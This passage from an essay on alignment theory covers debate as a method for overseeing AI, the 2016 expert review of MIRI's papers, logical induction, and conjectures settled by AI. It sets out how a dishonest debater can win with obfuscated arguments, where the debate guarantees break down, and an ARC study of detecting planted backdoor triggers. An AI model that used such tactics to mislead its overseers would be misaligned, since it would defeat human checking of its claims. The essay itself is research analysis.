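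Mathematicians have sometimes taken much longer to find an error. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. That theorem is also true, so in both cases the error was a reason to distrust the proof but not a good reason to think the statement was false.

### Debate: from analogy to theorem

Research on debate shows a different way theorists can go wrong. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to win arguments judged by a human. They hoped that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that whether this was true in any given setting was an empirical question.

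They supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to give separate counts for 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, where the true counts are 15 and 10. At least one of her counts must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about seven rounds of halving, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For all numbers with up to 300 digits, they would need about 1,000 rounds.

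Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one AI's answer without a debate is limited to problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. They described the comparison with real machine learning as only an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

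The theorem is correct, and its proof is only a few lines long. But Bob has to know which half of Alice's answer is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. The theorem assumes that he has enough computing power to do that.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials with human debaters and judges. Debaters defending wrong answers dodged questions and changed what they claimed to have meant. New rules dealt with these tactics, for example by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute. But they didn't stop *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

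Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. If the debaters keep dividing the range, any small piece that the judge checks will almost certainly contain no factor, as the dishonest debater claimed.

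A judge could probably learn to reject that trick. But Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they had been studying. Their method is to pick a relevant-sounding subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. You then argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer. If you repeat this enough times, you either reach a true claim or collect many false ones that you are allowed to assume.

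The judge can't reject an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be long too. In two of the honest arguments they wrote out, less than half of the structure contained about 30 steps. If 30 steps are each 99% certain and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 74%.

Irving and others had already pointed out that the best strategy in a debate might take too much computation to find. The trials showed that people could often create such debates in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano called their original hope "overly optimistic". They now thought that we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. This didn't contradict the 2018 theorem, which was about debaters with unlimited computing power.

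Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) then proved, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, that an honest debater can win in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could check. For a large program, they would have to explain why every part works.

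### The estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking problems into pieces, but gave Bob an easier job:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
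4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points if Bob's probabilities conflict with each other, or with the person's verdict, in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his next estimate will probably be off by 0.01. Alice therefore earns very little, and Bob never has to find the mistake.

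Under the theorem, Alice can guarantee herself a certain reward if she is honest and has a suitable argument, and Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that level if she is dishonest. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor, because he has to produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

A suitable argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. A number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. For example, suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if two of the eight are wrong, which can happen every time if each has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 12 steps that all have to be right, an error chance of about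 8% per step can break the chain every time, so ρ is 12.

Stability matters because Bob's work increases with ρ. In an argument with many levels, where each claim splits into q subclaims, the theorem's upper bound on his work is less than the work of writing out the whole argument only if ρ² is less than q. A chain never meets this condition, and neither does the example of the 12 studies. The bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10. A better proof might lower the bound, but for now the theorem is mainly evidence that such a protocol can exist.

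The first version of the theorem in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), from June 2025, was wrong, and a corrected version is dated July 2026. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given what we know about others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone, which can be very different. If exactly one of two subclaims is false and we don't know which, each has a 50% chance of being true, but once we learn that the first is true, the second's chance drops to zero. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

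In a comment on the announcement, Barnes said she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original question was how to tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated dishonest one, and the new protocol rejects both. She pointed out that this excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. The theorem's own proof is of this kind. Irving agreed with her that experiments are needed, and said that the guarantee also depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows, so it would fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

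Nobody knows how often people have stable arguments for the things they want to check. Brown-Cohen and Irving said that you can construct one by taking a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence. If three independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if all three read the same newspaper, the majority may be right only 90% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, discusses this problem. The protocol can't verify independence by asking the human judge, as its designers had acknowledged.

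Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* describes the first complete implementation of the protocol, in which language-model agents work on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

In this case, correcting the mathematical mistake took about a year. The assumption of unlimited computing power has caused problems since 2020, and researchers are still looking for a good replacement. A stricter standard of proof in 2018 would not have helped with this assumption, because the original theorem already met that standard.

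### What experts believed before 2026

Famous conjectures are better for comparing what experts believed without proof with what turned out to be true than the debate theorems, which are too recent for anyone to have had a long-standing opinion about them. AI systems settled several of these conjectures in the autumn of 2026.

Most experts believed the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and a proof found with AI in November showed that they were right. In effect, it means that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. In ARC's example, each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the scores behaved like coin tosses, their total over the first N numbers would usually be around √N. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the total never grows much faster than that. This heuristic argument supported the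 hypothesis before it was proved, and computers had also checked trillions of cases of the original statement.

Checking cases without such an argument can mislead. George Pólya suggested in 1919 that the same total never rises above zero after the first number. This holds for every N from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. The comparison with coin tosses would have given a reason to doubt this, because a running total of coin tosses keeps crossing zero.

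The *exponential time hypothesis* turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false unknowns can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and better methods took around 1.3ⁿ. The hypothesis was that, for some number c above 1, no method can beat cⁿ. In October OpenAI's AI found a method that beats cⁿ for every c above 1. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a core algorithm that an internal model had found without human input.

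The main evidence for this hypothesis was that capable people had looked for a faster method for decades without finding one. Christiano's worst-case standard similarly relies on people searching for a failure story and not finding one. The refutation shows that a long failed search by people may be weak evidence about what a more capable searcher would find. This is a concern for anyone designing defences against a system more capable than its designers.

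Matrix multiplication is harder to score because experts were right that much faster methods existed but wrong about the limit. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. Researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. In November OpenAI released a proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Ignoring constant factors, multiplying tables with 10,000 rows takes about a trillion operations with an exponent of 3, a billion with 9/4 and a hundred million with 2. The proof also refutes two conjectures that Henry Cohn and three colleagues made in 2005, since either would have implied an exponent of 2.

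### When an assumption turns out to be false

Many theorems in computer science assume the exponential time hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and both are now known to be false. The proofs are still valid, but a false assumption implies anything, including 2 + 2 = 5, so these theorems no longer support their conclusions.

The consequences depend on the direction of the proof. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved in 2015 that a much faster way to compute the edit distance between two strings (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) would refute the strong version. People took this as a reason to stop looking for a faster method. The refutation removes that reason, but it doesn't provide such a method, and there may not be one.

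We can translate other problems into 3-SAT. To colour a map with three colours so that neighbours always differ, we can use three unknowns for each region, one for each colour. One condition requires the region to have at least one of the colours, and others forbid it from sharing a colour with a neighbour. A map with n regions becomes a puzzle with 3n unknowns, so the new method for 3-SAT also speeds up map colouring.

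When an assumption is proved, results that were conditional on it become ordinary theorems with no further work. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by less than √x × ln x / (8π) for x above a few thousand. At x = 10²⁰, that bound is about 18 billion, while the true count is about two billion billion.

Kosoy plans to rely on well-supported conjectures where proofs are missing. The exponential time hypothesis was such a conjecture. The theorists who used it had at least stated it openly, so when it was refuted, everyone could see which results depended on it.

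We can't infer a reliable error rate from these outcomes. If we count matrix multiplication as a miss, experts were wrong in two cases out of three. Even in a random sample, that would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. This sample isn't random, because it consists of famous problems that happened to yield to AI systems in the same few months, and we don't know how the remaining conjectures will turn out. Experts also held the three beliefs with different degrees of confidence and for different reasons.

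A better estimate would start with a list of conjectures and record how confident people were in each before anyone settled it. Christiano and colleagues did something close to this when they took a random sample of unsolved problems in number theory and judged whether each conjecture had a convincing heuristic argument. If AI systems settle enough of those problems, researchers will be able to count how often the heuristic arguments were right. That rate would still be for number theory, where the statements are exact. An argument about whether an AI will deceive its developers can also fail because nobody has defined deception clearly enough.

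### What cheap proofs change

A decade ago, few people could write machine-checked proofs. MIRI's researchers had used a proof checker called HOL to study programs that verify proofs about their own successors. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Soares said the follow-up work was slow because HOL needed development, but he thought writing an idea as code helped to test it. In 2026, the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis came with a proof that a computer had already checked.

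If alignment theorists can get Lean proofs this easily, they should make fewer errors like those in Lemma 7. Lean would have rejected both the use of a random number where the inequality needed a fixed one and the step that made an upper bound smaller. It also would not have certified the original theorem about prover-estimator debate, provided someone had entered the mistaken definition as written. It would have accepted the 2018 theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power.

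Machine checking is particularly useful if the prover is an AI that people don't fully trust, because nobody has to read the proof, even if it is thousands of lines long and incomprehensible. People still have to read the statement being proved, including every definition in it, because a checker doesn't test whether the statement means what they intended.

Even for a simple problem, a correct proof can prove less than was asked. With a two-pan balance and one weight each of 1, 3, 9, 27 grams and so on, we can weigh any whole number of grams in exactly one way. To weigh a 5-gram object, for example, we put the 9 on one pan and the 3 and the 1 on the other, beside the object. When someone gave this problem to Aristotle, an AI prover, every step of its proof was correct, but it proved that there is always a way and left out the claim that there is only one.

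We would probably notice a missing phrase in a puzzle about weights, but it is harder to notice that a definition of stability uses the wrong kind of probability. A machine-checked theorem can also have assumptions that are never all true at once, in which case it applies to nothing. The same would be true of theorems that assume the exponential time hypothesis if that hypothesis is false. Someone who sees only that Lean accepted a proof won't know whether the theorem's assumptions can all be true together.

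AI provers can help with this problem too, by making it easier to test a definition before relying on it. A theorist with a new definition of stability could ask an AI to prove that the 12 studies have a ρ of 4 and the 12-step chain has a ρ of 12. If either proof fails, the definition may not capture what the theorist had in mind. The theorist could then ask for an example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions at once, to make sure there is one, and for the strangest example that does. A theorist working by hand might test one or two definitions this way, but an AI prover would make it practical to compare dozens before choosing one to build a theorem on.

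## The 2016 academic review of MIRI's papers

A proof checker can verify whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to judge whether the theorem was hard to find and whether it matters, and MIRI's researchers doubted that outsiders could easily do this for their work. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve experts to make these judgments in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

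### Who read what

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five:

1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on programs that verify proofs about their own successors.
2. *Optimal Predictors*, an unpublished draft in which Kosoy treats approximation algorithms in Bayesian terms.
3. *Inductive Coherence*, on giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them.
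4. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, the paper with the faulty Lemma 7.
5. An unpublished result on logical induction.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each of the first four papers. Two outside reviewers also read each paper, except the first, which had only one because few people had the right background. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI hadn't written up the fifth result and wanted it kept confidential, so Christiano reviewed it from a presentation, along with Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

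The outside reviewers judged the arguments, their novelty and difficulty, and what they added to our understanding of reasoning with limited deductive ability. Only the advisers had to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI.

Open Philanthropy asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more new staff. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped to write. The sample therefore wasn't meant to be MIRI's best work by academic standards. Soares thought another result, on how agents can reason about each other, would have impressed outsiders more than the first two papers on the list.

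Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better. They based this comparison on their general experience, since they didn't have another group's papers reviewed in the same way.

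The paper on HOL was the exception. Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but may replace its own code if it can prove that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can't prove its own consistency, so the old version can't prove that whatever its successor proves by the same rules is true. The paper avoids this problem by starting with a stock of extra assumptions about very large infinite sets and using one up at each replacement. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could support arbitrarily long chains of such replacements, and called the results an important milestone. The reviewer added that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

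Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy published reviews of only the three finished papers, so the public can't see what her reviewers disagreed about.

### Too easy, irrelevant or oddly presented

The harshest comment about difficulty came from an outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence", who said any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. The other outside reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. Both considered the result slight, but they disagreed about what was new. One knew of no earlier paper on unbounded delays, while the other cited a 2013 theorem that already covered some such delays. Open Philanthropy had chosen both for their expertise, so even specialists in the right field gave unreliable estimates of how hard and how original the work was.

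If Yudkowsky is right that the useful ideas in AI safety will have simple cores, calling a result easy is no criticism. The HOL paper shows that a result can also be difficult without being especially relevant. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but rated it less promising than usual for AI safety. This adviser expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, in which case Gödel's theorem would rarely get in the systems' way.

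The advisers' main complaint about "Inductive Coherence" was again its relevance. The paper describes properties that a reasoner's beliefs will eventually have. An adviser pointed out that such a reasoner could still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time. A reasoner that missed the same patterns could be safe if it knew how unsure to be. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which fixes Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how well its actions will turn out. Soares agreed that this was good research, but expected other people to do it without MIRI.

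Running time raised the same issue. An outside reviewer observed that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2^(2ⁿ) steps, it needs about four billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10. Soares replied that the existing theories of ideal reasoning can't run on any computer, so he counted even a doubly exponential algorithm as progress. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found it odd, "if not self-defeating", to assume unlimited computing power in a theory about limited computing power.

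The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, AI has advanced mainly through deep learning, so we seem to be in the case they were most pessimistic about.

Other complaints were about presentation. "Inductive Coherence" didn't mention safety, and "Asymptotic Convergence" used its own notation for a problem that already had a standard one. One reviewer asked why the latter didn't use the simplest method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper's example of repeated coin tosses was meant to show that this method fails. The reviewer had read closely enough to find the gaps in Lemma 7, so a clearer paper would probably have prevented the misunderstanding. Another professor, who had looked at a few other MIRI papers "not very carefully",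 thought MIRI's authors were smart but lacked "real computer science sensibilities".

### What Soares expected

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these chances for what an outside reviewer would think:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The only outside reviewer praised it |
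| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Reviews were very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical |

He was broadly right about the last three. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer found some.

Soares's successful predictions aren't evidence that MIRI's work was valuable. He may have understood why outsiders wouldn't see its value, but he would have made the same predictions if he had known that the work had little value. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

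In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with "pretty much all" of the review that contained the remark about a day or two. He said neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was particularly compelling on its own, and that he had thought of them as a single result. He was interested in the difficulty of combining the two.

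The digits of π show why someone would want to combine "Asymptotic Convergence" and "Inductive Coherence". The first paper deals with patterns, such as the one that justifies giving a distant digit a 10% chance of being 7. The second deals with logical relations, such as the fact that a digit can't be both 7 and 3, so the chances of those two can't add up to more than 100%. The simplest algorithms for the two tasks turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction.

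This is a fair account of how research often works, but it was hard for the outside reviewers to act on, since each reviewed only one paper. A critic later argued that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a fairer hearing, and that if 100 hours of study by a sympathetic person weren't enough, MIRI had little prospect of persuading the rest of the field.

Soares replied that the choice of papers had been an honest miscommunication. He had wanted to submit the incompatibility itself, and the review process didn't suit the two papers. Soares and Dewey also misunderstood each other. Dewey kept asking which specific failure an AI would suffer if its designers didn't understand uncertainty about mathematics. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Dewey's summary halfway through showed how many of Soares's points he had taken to mean something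 else.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues try to describe good reasoning by someone who hasn't had time to work out all the consequences of what they know. Ordinary probability theory rules such people out, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If a certain digit of π is 7, that fact follows from any mathematical truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who obeyed the rule would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

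The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that will be worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. The prices may change every day. A slow, reliable process proves theorems one by one, which settles the value of some shares.

A trader is a rule for buying and selling at each day's prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a *logical inductor*.

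Suppose the market always charges 50 cents for a share in "this digit of π is 7", whichever digit it is. A trader sells one share for each of 1,000 digits, waiting for some of them to be calculated before selling more, so that it never has too much at stake. It collects $500 and pays out about $100. It can keep doing this forever, so the market fails the criterion. A logical inductor's price has to move towards 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits better.

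Older arguments for probability theory also require that nobody be able to make a guaranteed profit from you. Only someone who knew every theorem could meet this requirement, because a bookmaker who knew one theorem that you didn't could beat you. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker requirement, which allows traders to win some money from a logical inductor and a trader with unlimited computing power to win any amount.

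"Logical Induction" proves that a computer program can meet the criterion. Roughly, each day the program takes more traders from a list of all the efficient traders and adds them to one combined trader. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader would not buy or sell anything.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version, describes the properties that follow from the criterion. A reasoner that lacked one of these properties would give some trader a way to make unlimited money.

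- *Prices settle down.* If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever.
- *Beliefs become consistent in the limit.* If one statement implies another, its final price can't be higher.
- *Beliefs run ahead of proof.* Suppose an efficient program produces a list of theorems, and the proof of the nth arrives on day 2ⁿ. The proof of the 30th won't arrive for about a billion days. As n grows, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
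- *Self-reference does no harm.* Consider the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is lower, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If the price is higher, it is false and they should sell. The price approaches 50 cents.

The paper also answers a 2016 reviewer who had asked why anyone should care about the particular properties in "Inductive Coherence". Garrabrant and colleagues collected twelve requirements that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for good reasoning of this kind. They designed their program to meet two of them (that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it) and proved that the other ten follow. This makes the criterion look much less arbitrary than a list of desirable properties would.

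Logical induction doesn't answer the complaint about running time. In the criterion, "efficiently" applies to the traders, not the inductor, and the guarantees come with no useful estimate of how long they take to hold. Prices could be nonsense for the first billion days without violating the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time. Kosoy's regret bound is extremely weak, but it does give the rate at which losses shrink. A logical inductor also doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, described the algorithm as computable but inefficient, and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The adviser who worried that a system might be certain of something it hadn't proved could have made the same objection to logical induction.

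### One admiring reviewer

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It had doubts about the research, so it gave $500,000 in 2016 instead. It said it could have argued for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the alignment problem at length when very few others did, had drawn capable people into the field, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. But Open Philanthropy also distrusted its own verdict. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. That might mean that the work looks better to people who understand it, or that people who already share MIRI's assumptions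 are more likely to spend years on such topics. One adviser's opinion isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. It attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable.

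The weight one favourable review deserves depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had approached, which it didn't report. If each of ten outstanding researchers has a 10% chance of admiring a mediocre result, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. But a funder that backs long shots may reasonably give one well-informed enthusiast more weight than several lukewarm readers, since an idea that later proves important can look unpromising to most people at first.

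In 2018 a philosopher of science complained publicly about the larger grant. It was more than twice the size of a prestigious European starting grant, the explanation was brief, and the paper behind it had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal. She had asked for the criteria, and Open Philanthropy told her it didn't have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. She proposed asking at least two or three experts and publishing their reasons without their names.

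Others replied that computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and that a version of the paper had appeared at one in 2017. This is true, but Garrabrant and colleagues left the proofs out of that version to save space and referred readers to the full paper, which MIRI's web page still described as a preprint in July 2026. After what happened with Lemma 7, it matters whether anyone independent had checked the proofs, but the conference's referees approved an outline of the theory, so its publication is little evidence that anyone had.

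The complaint was right about transparency. Anyone can read the 2016 reviews and see that two experts contradicted each other about earlier work, or that a reviewer overlooked the point of an example. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can check the more influential 2017 review in this way.

### Why Dewey still had doubts

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He thought there was about a 10% chance that MIRI's research on the foundations of reasoning, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

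Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply in practice. MIRI wanted a complete description of good reasoning derived from a few principles, and he had found no case where anyone had used such a description to fix or design a real AI system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, which two accomplished researchers told him had inspired them, but he thought this was much less than MIRI was hoping for. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that better precedents were the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which engineers use all the time.

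Dewey also thought other research was more promising, particularly Christiano's idea of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, MIRI's theory would add little. He put the chance that MIRI's research would be useful at about 20% before taking such alternatives into account.

His remaining reason was that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic. He decided that MIRI's unusual style probably couldn't explain this. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and had praised the one on HOL. Researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so they weren't ignoring everything it wrote.

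But Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought so. He attributed most philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He acknowledged that the same might explain AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's other work, but thought this less likely because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied that work closely and been convinced of its value.

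Even so, he favoured supporting MIRI at about its existing size. Other funders were likely to neglect this research, and he thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

### How far outsiders could judge

The reviewers were most useful on correctness. They found gaps that the authors had missed and that Soares hadn't expected, and they didn't need to sympathize with MIRI's aims to find them. Their opinions about difficulty and novelty were less consistent, though they still distinguished the HOL paper from the others. On relevance, they disagreed with MIRI mainly about what future AI systems would be like and whether anyone could make them safe without a theory of their reasoning, and a professor of online learning has no special knowledge of either question.

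The review is reasonable evidence that the three published papers were modest contributions, and Soares conceded this for two of them. It is weaker evidence about the research programme. No outsider reviewed logical induction, the result MIRI valued most, until after the first grant, and the papers came from one organisation over 18 months. Other kinds of alignment theory may also be easier to assess, since a computer scientist could check a regret bound or one of ARC's error curves without first accepting a view about superintelligence.

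The track record Soares hoped for would make such judgements easier only if somebody writes down in advance what would count as success. Open Philanthropy could have asked MIRI, the advisers and the outside reviewers which of the five results other researchers would be using in ten years, and for what. Anyone could then have checked in 2026 who had been right.

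## What mathematicians can publish and get credit for under each standard

The 2016 reviewers were advising a funder. A mathematician who wants a university post has to satisfy the referees of a journal or conference, and then a hiring committee that may know nothing about alignment. Referees and hiring committees are used to some, but not all, of the work that the four standards produce.

### Theorems

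The theorem standard fits academic habits best. Its unit of output is a paper that states a theorem and proves it, and established conferences have accepted such papers from alignment researchers:

- *Learning theory.* COLT, the field's main conference, published Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds for a broad class of decisions in 2025.
- *Theoretical computer science.* In the same year ITCS published a paper by Christiano and three ARC colleagues. An attacker plants a rare trigger that changes what a program does, and a defender has to notice when the trigger appears. The paper works out when the defender can succeed.
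- *Logic.* "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving in 2015. The short version of "Logical Induction" appeared in 2017 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge.
- *Machine learning.* NeurIPS published Turner's theorem about power in 2021, and ICML published the theorem on doubly-efficient debate in 2024.

Specialists judge the paper, but they don't always read all of it. Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions* ask for every proof and set no page limit, though they warn that reviewers may stop reading after 12 pages. A theorem with a long proof can therefore be published before anyone except its authors has checked the whole argument.

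Computer science departments count papers at such conferences as ordinary evidence of research ability, so the applicant doesn't have to persuade anyone that alignment matters. Mathematics departments usually give more weight to journals, so a conference paper may help an applicant less there.

In an online discussion of the 2016 review, MIRI's staff said that freedom from the pressure to publish was an advantage of working at a non-profit, and that it would be a mistake to recreate that pressure for themselves. In their view, Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors was useful research that would do little to win over academics. Their paper on how agents can reason about each other was at the opposite extreme. It was the only work they had sent to Open Philanthropy that they had written for academic publication, and UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, accepted it. They thought logical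 induction served both as useful research and as a way to win over academics.

Soares also complained that referees find it much harder to judge afterwards how difficult an insight was than how difficult it was to formalise. The proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead that its main author, Scott Garrabrant, had noticed the incompatibility that led to logical induction. An author who wants credit under the theorem standard therefore has a reason to spend time on hard proofs, even where finding the right question was the greater achievement.

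### Worst-case arguments

Under Christiano's standard, a researcher produces either a proposed training method or a story of how one could fail. Both usually appear on ARC's website or on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The people who try to find the next failure judge the work.

Christiano expected academic theorists to be hard to win over. In *My research methodology* he attributed this partly to the taste of theoretical computer science and its "increasing unwillingness to engage in hard-to-formalize activities". He didn't think theorists had a principled reason to move so quickly to exact definitions. They began studying interactive proofs, in which one party tries to convince another by answering questions, with an intuitive idea of "cheating" that no one could yet define. He also observed that academics tend to choose problems they expect to solve. These are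 one person's impressions, although he trained in theoretical computer science.

ARC offered money instead of academic credit in its public contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge in early 2022. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was about $7,800, and 28% of the proposals earned money.

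ARC's contest was quick and open to anyone, and it rewarded ideas that fell short of a solution. But ARC set the question and chose the winners itself, and a hiring committee is unlikely to know how significant one of its prizes is.

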